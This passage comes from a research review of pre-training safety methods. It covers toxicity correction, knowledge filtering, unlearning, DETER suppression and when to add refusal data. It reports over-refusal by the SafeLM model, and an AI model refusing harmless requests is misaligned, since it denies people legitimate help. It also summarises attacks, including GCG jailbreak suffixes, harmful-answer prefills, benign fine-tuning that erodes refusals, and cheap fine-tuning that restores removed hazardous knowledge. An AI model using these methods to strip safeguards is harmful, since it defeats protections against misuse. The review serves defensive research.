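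They then corrected the models in several ways, including a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on general assistant data, and DPO, a common form of preference training. In steering, a program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes, without changing the model's weights.

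The table gives average toxicity scores, on a 0 to 100 scale, from Perspective API, a widely used scoring service. Toxigen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that language models tend to complete with toxic text.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean pre-training | Toxigen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
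|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Pre-training on toxic text made the model worse without correction but better with every correction. The benefit was only about two points for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 11 and 17 points for DPO. The steered models became more toxic again once toxic text exceeded 10% of the pre-training data.

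Steering raises the loss on ordinary web text, so it is fairer to compare models with similar losses. Strong steering raised the loss to 2.88 in the clean model and to 3.23 in the model pre-trained with toxic data. Medium steering of the model with toxic data gave a loss of 2.85, close to that of the strongly steered clean model. Between these two, toxic pre-training more than halved toxicity on Toxigen, from 19.8 to 8.2, but made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3 for the clean model and 14.3 for the other). The DPO result is more convincing because the losses there were 2.71 and 2.73.

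Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both models without steering. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. With 200 requests, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores features. A network has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so the directions it uses for them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

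E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the one for talking about religion, then removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of religion. At an overlap of 0.4, this unwanted loss falls to 0.4 units.

In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell towards the average as Li and colleagues added examples. They measured entanglement only in this network, so the evidence from the real models is less direct. A simple classifier reading the activity of single attention heads (small components of the network) identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on clean data. The first model also had more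 very accurate heads, which are the ones steering uses. This shows that it represented toxicity more distinctly.

The design also has a weakness, because it did not match training budgets. The amount of clean text stayed constant, so the models with toxic data trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. Still, it is hard to see how a few billion extra tokens of 4chan would reduce toxicity just by adding to the amount of training text.

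Korbak and colleagues advise against letting a model learn bad behaviour and correcting it later, while Li and colleagues recommend an approach much like that one. The two studies compared different things, however. Korbak and colleagues never gave late feedback to a model with clean pre-training, and Li and colleagues never labelled their 4chan text. Both results make sense if a model needs to see toxic text in order to avoid it, and if labelling that text from the start works better than correcting the model afterwards. An experiment with labelled and unlabelled 4chan text, followed by DPO, would test this directly.

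### Larger models and current post-training

A model with 124 million weights is small by current standards, but labels in pre-training have since worked in larger ones. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web address of the source in front of each document. They repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test on a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the output was several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model given no address. The last 10% of pre-training had no addresses, so the effect survived 16 billion tokens of unlabelled text. Nobody had scored the documents for toxicity, so the model had evidently learned from the text itself that Wikipedia articles contain few insults.

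The largest-scale evidence concerns ability rather than toxicity. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents and put a quality label, from low to high, in front of each. When they continued the pre-training of a model with 7.5 billion weights, the labels raised its average benchmark score from 46.8 to 53.1. After supervised fine-tuning, models with labels at both stages led models with labels at neither by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, on a partly different set of tests. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to fine-tuning data that is already uniformly good, so the labels have few differences in quality to mark.

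Resistance to hostile prompts has held up better. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two markers with 844 content features, which a separate part of the network reads, so the text being written cannot overwrite them. The team trained a model with 3 billion weights this way from the start and steered it towards a chosen concept. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size, on the same steered conversations with the steering instruction in the prompt. They then trained an attacker to write text that would make each model drop the concept. The attacker succeeded with 2 of 37 concepts against the new model and 21 of 47 against Pythia.

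The two models differ in more than the training stage, so Castillo and colleagues also built a model with 400 million weights and a control trained on the same data. Under attack, the steerable model scored at least 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the control scored at most 0.83. But no model received the separate channel only in fine-tuning, so the architecture may explain the result as much as the early start does. Attacks that write directly into the network's internal activity weakened the protection about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

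The amount of compute needed for labelling depends on the labels. By the usual estimate, which Cui and colleagues use, training takes six operations per weight for each token and reading takes two. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity classifier was as large as their model, so scoring the corpus took about a third as much compute as training on it. For a model with 7 billion weights, scoring with the same classifier would take about 0.6% as much compute as training. Richer labels still require a lot of compute. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a corpus of entirely fresh text for their method would take about half as much compute as pre-training.

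It is harder to judge how far Li and colleagues' result carries over. Their DPO data was of the kind developers use for real assistants, but they did not test reinforcement learning or post-training on hundreds of billions of tokens. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) at least shows that the effects of small changes late in pre-training can persist through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Replacing the last 500 million tokens of web text with safety text reduced the later decline in safe behaviour from 51.2 to 35.7 on one test of unsafe requests and from 11.8 to 7.2 on another.

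The model with 10% toxic data was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If only 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were toxic, it would still contain 15 billion toxic tokens. The toxic text that filters miss may therefore give a large model enough examples, unless the share of toxic data matters more than the total amount. The toy experiment varied both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

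Findings on whether to remove toxic text are still mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports findings consistent with those of Li and colleagues. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages before training made models much less toxic, with little effect on their other abilities. This matches the results for the uncorrected models in the table, which also produced less toxic output when trained on cleaner data, but it doesn't show which model would be better after DPO.

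Some developers still filter pre-training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual and other unsuitable content and sensitive personal data from the pre-training corpus, then added a separate round of safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The case for removal is much stronger for personal data than for insults, because a model can't recite a private phone number it has never seen, but it can make a new insult from ordinary words and so needs examples of insults to learn to avoid them.

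## Removing hazardous knowledge before or after it is learned

The argument about phone numbers also applies to scientific knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A developer can delete the relevant documents before pre-training, or train on everything and suppress the knowledge afterwards. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and train them further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Researchers therefore judge a safeguard by how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge. Safeguards applied in pre-training do better by that measure. But at the sizes tested so far, someone with suitable data could undo even the best of these safeguards for less than $100.

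### Suppressing knowledge in a finished model

Post-hoc unlearning is fine-tuning that tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The usual baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which minimises

‖h(x_target) − k·u‖² + α·‖h(x_other) − h₀(x_other)‖²

Here h is the network's activity at a middle layer, h₀ is that activity before unlearning, u is a random direction, and k and α are constants. The first term pushes the activity on the unwanted topic towards noise, and the second keeps the activity on other text close to its original value. Circuit breaking has the same two aims, but it pushes the activity on harmful text to be at right angles to its original direction.

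In its usual form, RMU changes only parts of three layers, so much of what the model knew may survive elsewhere in the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found signs of this in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match an untreated model's loss on biology, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million.

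Benign fine-tuning helps to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dual-use biology undid circuit breaking. The articles could hardly have taught the models that biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights, whereas the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

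O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents pass this stage and stay in the corpus.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes the documents it judges to be about the dual-use topics.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless biology documents that the blocklist catches. The researchers didn't use it for pre-training, and deleted everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents. They made two filtered versions of the mid-training data, one using the blocklist alone (9.4% deleted) and one using both the blocklist and the classifier (5.0% deleted). They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

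They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

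Before any further training, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering, scoring slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on the harder version. Combining it with adversarial training on the network's internal activity changed little overall. But under adversarial fine-tuning, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the forbidden topics, more than ten times as much as the models with post-hoc safeguards.

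That is still only 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in pre-training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much training, but argue that the text would be harder to get than the computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be even harder to assemble.

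The argument fails where the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Performance on viral proteins fell, especially in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Training on the withheld sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost under $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

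### What circuit breaking adds to a filter

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous facts from its prompt or a search tool, and circuit breaking helps prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, asked with and without the abstract. Using both safeguards therefore protects a model in two situations where one alone would fail.

The combination also helped against prompts containing 16 solved examples and against attacks on the network's internal activity, but it added little resistance to fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the forbidden topics and then gave it the abstract, every combination of safeguards failed.

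The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone. The weakness can be useful when a model stays on the developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only.

### Filtering tokens and reserving weights

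Filtering out whole documents misses some of the targeted material and throws away useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology intact. About 77% of the documents in their corpus contained some medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, so it missed many medical passages. About half the tokens in the flagged documents weren't medical and would be lost if those documents were removed.

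They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. One version of their method leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. A model trained with the first version gave bullying and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism.

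Filtering also had to start early. In models with up to 521 million weights, starting token filtering 40% of the way through pre-training made it about ten times less effective. The models had already learned a good deal of medicine by then, and further training on other subjects didn't remove it.

Every filter depends on correct labels, and Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce that dependence. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic. Text labelled unwanted changes only the reserved weights. Text labelled safe trains the network with those weights switched off, and text with an uncertain label trains all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

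Unwanted text that the labels miss still mostly changes the reserved weights, because those weights already handle the topic. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. On Wikipedia, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on data that had also been filtered to remove medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method uses about 5% more compute, and the developer also gets a full version of the model for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the idea with a separate module for each of four dual-use fields, in models with about 800 million weights.

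### Suppression during pre-training

All these methods aim to leave a model without hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching it false information. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but the researchers found no convincing gain over filtering alone. The false papers also often raised scores on the test, perhaps because text that merely resembles biology helps a model guess the answers.

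Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a better use for the deleted documents. Their method trains the model to make medical text less likely, at regular intervals throughout pre-training:

1. A classifier ranks the documents in a collection of educational web pages by medical content. The researchers remove the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens. This catches 99% of the medical documents, though more than half of what it removes isn't medical.
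2. They keep the most medical part of the removed text, equal to 5% of the corpus, as a suppression set.
3. They pre-train on the filtered corpus in the ordinary way.
4. Every 50 steps, they take one step on the suppression set in the opposite direction, so that the loss on medical text rises.

Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η·∇L(ordinary text)

θ ← θ + c·η·∇L(medical text)

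where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, and c for the strength of suppression, which was 5 in most models and 3 in the largest. Since there is only one extra step in 50, the method needs about 2% more compute.

Raising the loss this way is known to damage general ability in a finished model, because the loss can rise without limit. Here the roughly 49 ordinary training steps between suppressions repair the damage. The researchers tried six gentler objectives in a small model, such as one that stops raising the loss once a word is as unlikely as it would be under random guessing. None gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

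DETER's optimiser keeps separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary steps and suppression steps. When the researchers used a single set for both, medical loss was far higher at the end of pre-training, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also made the model much worse at biology.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model. They compared DETER with document filtering, token filtering, and RMU applied to the filtered model. They gave RMU as many medical tokens as DETER's suppression steps used. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning each model needed.

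| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. DETER reduced general ability only slightly, raising the loss on ordinary web text by 0.01 to 0.04 compared with no filtering. It reduced biology ability more, raising the loss on biology exam answers by 0.59 in the largest model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone.

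The largest model had 1.03 billion weights and was pre-trained on about 20.6 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. With DETER, restoring its PubMed loss took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering but only 0.01% of the pre-training total. At 40,960 tokens per step, that is about 51 steps for DETER and two or three for filtering.

The same paper tests timing more cleanly than the comparison with RMU, which is a different method. In the 521-million-weight model, the researchers applied DETER's objective to the same medical documents after pre-training, with a penalty to protect general ability. This model needed 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, whereas DETER needed 13.5 times as much, with a similar increase in general loss. Suppression seems to last because it is interleaved with ordinary training.

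It's less clear that DETER's models are ignorant in the way filtered ones are. Before fine-tuning, the 521-million-weight model's loss on PubMed was 11.1 higher than the unfiltered model's. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a total loss of 11.5, so the model almost certainly did worse than guessing. A model that had never learned medicine would not do that, so this one must have learned to avoid medical wording. That is closer to suppression than to ignorance, yet it was much harder to remove than the avoidance RMU produces. Whether knowledge was hidden or never learned therefore doesn't fully explain how well its removal withstands fine-tuning.

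The advantage also shrinks on a different test. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest models for 0.08% of pre-training and measured their loss on the right answers to medical questions. By the end, DETER was still ahead of document filtering, but token filtering matched it. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet tried combining DETER with token filtering. They also pre-trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

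### When to start suppressing

Glarou and Jaggi then varied when suppression began. They applied the filter from the start in every run, and when suppression began later, they shortened the intervals between suppression steps so that each model received the same number. They also adjusted the suppression strength to keep general loss about equal. The table shows the fine-tuning needed relative to document filtering, with the rise in loss on biology exam answers in brackets.

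| Weights | From the start | From 20% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 times (1.01) | 3.0 times (0.90) | 3.7 times (1.18) |
| 224 million | 4.1 times (0.73) | 6.1 times (0.72) | 6.8 times (0.96) |
| 521 million | 13.5 times (0.70) | not tested | 16.0 times (1.02) |

Starting suppression 60% of the way through training gave the most resistance at every model size but did the most damage to biology performance. In the largest model tested, suppression from the start kept about 85% of that resistance and did noticeably less damage. The shorter interval doesn't explain why late suppression gives more resistance, because using it from the start in the smallest model increased resistance only 2.8 times.

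They suggest that early in training a network hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppressing one harms the others. Larger networks may separate them sooner, which would explain why starting early became more attractive as model size increased. However, the damage to biology in the table was never clearly worse with an early start, even in the smallest model. Alternatively, ordinary training after early suppression may undo some of its effect, as the general pattern of forgetting would predict.

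This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that late filtering works badly, because with late filtering the model first learns the material. In DETER's late runs, the filter had already kept most of the material out, and only the active suppression started late. The next section covers results on when to introduce safety data, which teaches behaviour instead of withholding facts.

### Durable in one paper, fragile in another

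In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments filtering held up against hundreds of millions of tokens, and in Glarou and Jaggi's it fell to a hundred thousand. Here are the figures for filtering alone in four studies:

| Study | Model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Questions on dual-use biology | Withstood up to 305 million | 0.06% |
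| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Up to 3 billion weights, proteins | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the measure. Two or three training steps are too few to teach a model medicine but enough to teach it the style of a journal article. The unfiltered model used as the target had trained on educational web pages, not specifically on PubMed, so fine-tuning gave the filtered model practice in the test's style that the target lacked. The gap to close was also small, because filtering had raised the largest model's PubMed loss by only 0.21.

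Glarou and Jaggi's own figures support this reading. Before fine-tuning, their filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss on medical exam answers 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. By the time it reached the target on PubMed, the gap had grown to 1.54. Fine-tuning had "undone" the filter as measured on PubMed, but the exam answers showed no recovery of medical knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also warns that a lower loss on scientific papers can partly reflect familiarity with their formatting.

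The Wikipedia experiment avoids this because its corpus, fine-tuning text and test all had the same style. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million, and the filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up. That is about 62% of what the filter had removed, roughly what we would expect if the model really had to learn the subject.

The subjects also differ. Medical information appears in most documents, so even a strict filter leaves a model with some of it. The facts in O'Brien and colleagues' test are easier to keep out completely because they come from a narrow specialist literature.

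Model size may also matter, but the studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Larger protein models took more tokens to recover. In Rathi and Radford's language models, recovery took a smaller share of pre-training compute as size increased, although the gap between filtering and RMU widened. Measuring how much each cause contributes to the difference would require fine-tuning all these models on the same text and testing them on the same questions.

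### Facts and dispositions

Filtering worked for hazardous biology but not for toxicity, where some exposure to toxic text had made later correction easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, so a model can't work them out once those documents are gone. They think dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, need no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. To check this, they tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out generally harmful content, and found that these weren't consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered models.

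A developer may still want a model to behave well when someone asks about a subject it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

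The proposed explanation is that the model only has to detect whether it has trained on such words before, which is much easier than classifying familiar words as offensive or not. This shortcut has a drawback, because token filtering also made small models worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, although they could still recognise both as medical. A developer who wants a model to discuss part of a field and refuse the rest therefore has to train the model on that field and rely on post-training to control how it uses the knowledge.

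Practical skills are harder to filter out than facts. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that causing real harm may also require other abilities, such as using tools. A model can learn from many harmless documents how to plan an experiment or find a mistake in a procedure, so a filter that selects by topic would probably leave those skills intact.

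## When to add safety data during pre-training

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning certain facts, but it can't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually teach refusal in post-training, and later fine-tuning often undoes part of it, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. In small models, adding safety data to pre-training has made refusals last longer. The best time to start is much less clear. The main experiment on start times also varied the amount of safety data. In a better-matched experiment, adding the data only at the end of pre-training protected against hostile prompts at least as well as adding it throughout.

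### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants for one pass through Alpaca, a common set of general instructions with answers. They sent each assistant 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness. The share of replies given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further.

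Part of the reason is that safety training may mainly change how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time. They attribute this to the training data, because people don't write examples in which a reply starts badly and then recovers.

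Fine-tuning can supply that practice, so safety training doesn't have to be shallow just because it comes late. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the assistant further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. To keep it useful, they also included ordinary instructions. The five-token attack then succeeded 2.8% of the time, and benign fine-tuning did less damage. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

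The problem persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs on seven of the models, while fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened them in only one model.

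Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds about as well as before in every version. At the last token before the reply, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. These versions evidently still distinguished harmful requests, but the distinction was less likely to affect their replies.

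*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion and traces the damage to the last layers. In its experiments, attack success rates reached up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Forcing the reply to open with a refusal could halve the rate without changing the weights.

### Rewriting and marking harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that models need safety training before they have absorbed unsafe habits. They prepared a corpus for models with 1.7 billion weights as follows:

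1. Two classifiers score each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the higher score counts.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion weights rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the risks. One original page displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful.
3. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 become dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker politely refuses and gives a reason.
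4. The Llama model turns those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
5. In a further version, a special marker appears at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of positions, and never in safe text.

The marker resembles the "bad" label of Korbak and colleagues, but its position is random, so it may come before the harmful words. It can still carry information. A model that has learned the pattern well should give the marker a probability of about 5% anywhere in text it is sure is harmful, and close to zero in safe text. SafeBeam, a way of generating replies, uses this probability as a warning. It keeps several partial replies at once and repeats these steps:

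1. It extends each partial reply with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extension, it calculates how likely the marker would be to come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities.
4. It keeps the most probable of the rest.

Suppose four possible openings to a reply about burglary have marker probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if the model would most likely have written one of them. It always keeps half the openings, so it can't produce a safe reply when all of them are harmful. It also needs extra computation for every token, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn it off.

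### What safety pre-training added

Before post-training, the standard base model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. Maini and colleagues then gave all the models nearly the same post-training, in which about 10% of the examples were refusals, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K. These are the attack success rates after that benign fine-tuning:

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
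|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus markers | about 8% |

The model trained on raw text had safety data only in post-training, while the last four models had it at both stages. So the experiment shows that safety data in pre-training adds to the effect of post-training, but not that either stage could replace the other. On nine ability tests, the model with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9%, and the raw-text model averaged 42.8%.

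Training only on the safest pages gave the worst result, which Maini and colleagues blame on the lack of harmful examples. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show another way safe data can fail. They invented a small world of drugs and effects, in which the only unsafe questions are about which drug causes a given harm. They removed every answer to these questions from the training data but left in statements of drugs' side effects. The model could still work out the answers by reversing those statements, and it answered 30.6% of the questions unsafely when the attacker supplied the first word of the reply. When they rewrote the unsafe answers as warnings instead of removing them, the rate was 43.0%.

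The experiments with markers come closest to testing timing. When Maini and colleagues used markers only in post-training, on a model with ordinary pre-training, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%. They compare this with 8% for markers in pre-training and conclude that late markers are brittle. But the 8% model had apparently also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Compared with the same training without markers, late markers lowered the rate by about 9 points (from 38.8%) and early ones by about 12 (from 20.0%), a much smaller difference.

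The post-training in this experiment may also have been weak. Qi, Panda and colleagues had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K as well, and its attack success rate rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. A rate of 38.8% after the same kind of data suggests that the small model's refusals were unusually fragile to begin with, so safety pre-training might add less to a model with thorough post-training. (It isn't clear how far the rate rose, either. Maini and colleagues describe it as near zero before the mathematics training, but also write that it nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10%.)

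Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later tested SafeLM, the model that came out of this project, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models did. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3%, but its attack success rate rose. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from refusing too much, which seems to be a result of its post-training.

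Preparing the data takes a lot of compute relative to training a model this small. By the usual estimate, scoring 600 billion tokens with a 7-billion-weight classifier, the size of the larger one used here, takes 1.4 times as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-weight model on them. For a 32-billion-weight model, the same scoring would take about 7% as much compute as training. A developer could also reuse the rewritten pages to train later models.

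### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60%

Maini and colleagues used safety data from the first step. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, who include five of the same researchers, tests whether a later start works better. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each, and added the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until a model received this data, it trained only on text with the harmful pages removed. The design therefore compares different lengths of filtered training, and no model began with unfiltered web text. They also ran a version without the markers.

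They tested every model after pre-training, after post-training, and then after one pass through GSM8K. They generated replies with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling from the ten most likely tokens at each step.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
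| Attack with an optimised suffix | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received safety data was the least safe. The paper is slightly inconsistent about when to start adding safety data for the best results after benign fine-tuning. The chart's caption gives 0% or 20% of the way through pre-training, the description of the results gives roughly 20%, and the summary gives 20% or 60%, so only 20% is consistent with all three.

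For the attack in the last row, GCG searched for a string that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure". With SafeBeam, models given safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training resisted this attack significantly better than those given it from the start or not at all. This is the only test in which starting earliest did not give the best result with SafeBeam. GCG chose the string without accounting for SafeBeam, and an attack that did account for it might produce a different ranking.

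Starting early did no obvious harm to ability. Sam and colleagues ran seven standard tests, and the last column below averages the five that the table doesn't list separately:

| Safety data from | All seven tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 48.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 47.5% |
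| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 48.4% |

The researchers say that starting earlier helps slightly on average, and they attribute this to the quality of the synthetic text. Most of the benefit comes from TriviaQA, where the score with the earliest start is twice the score with the latest. Scores on the other five tests show no trend.

The effect on harmless requests was also small. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0% or 20% complied with slightly more of Alpaca's harmless instructions. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to somewhat more refusals, but when the models complied, their answers were more often helpful.

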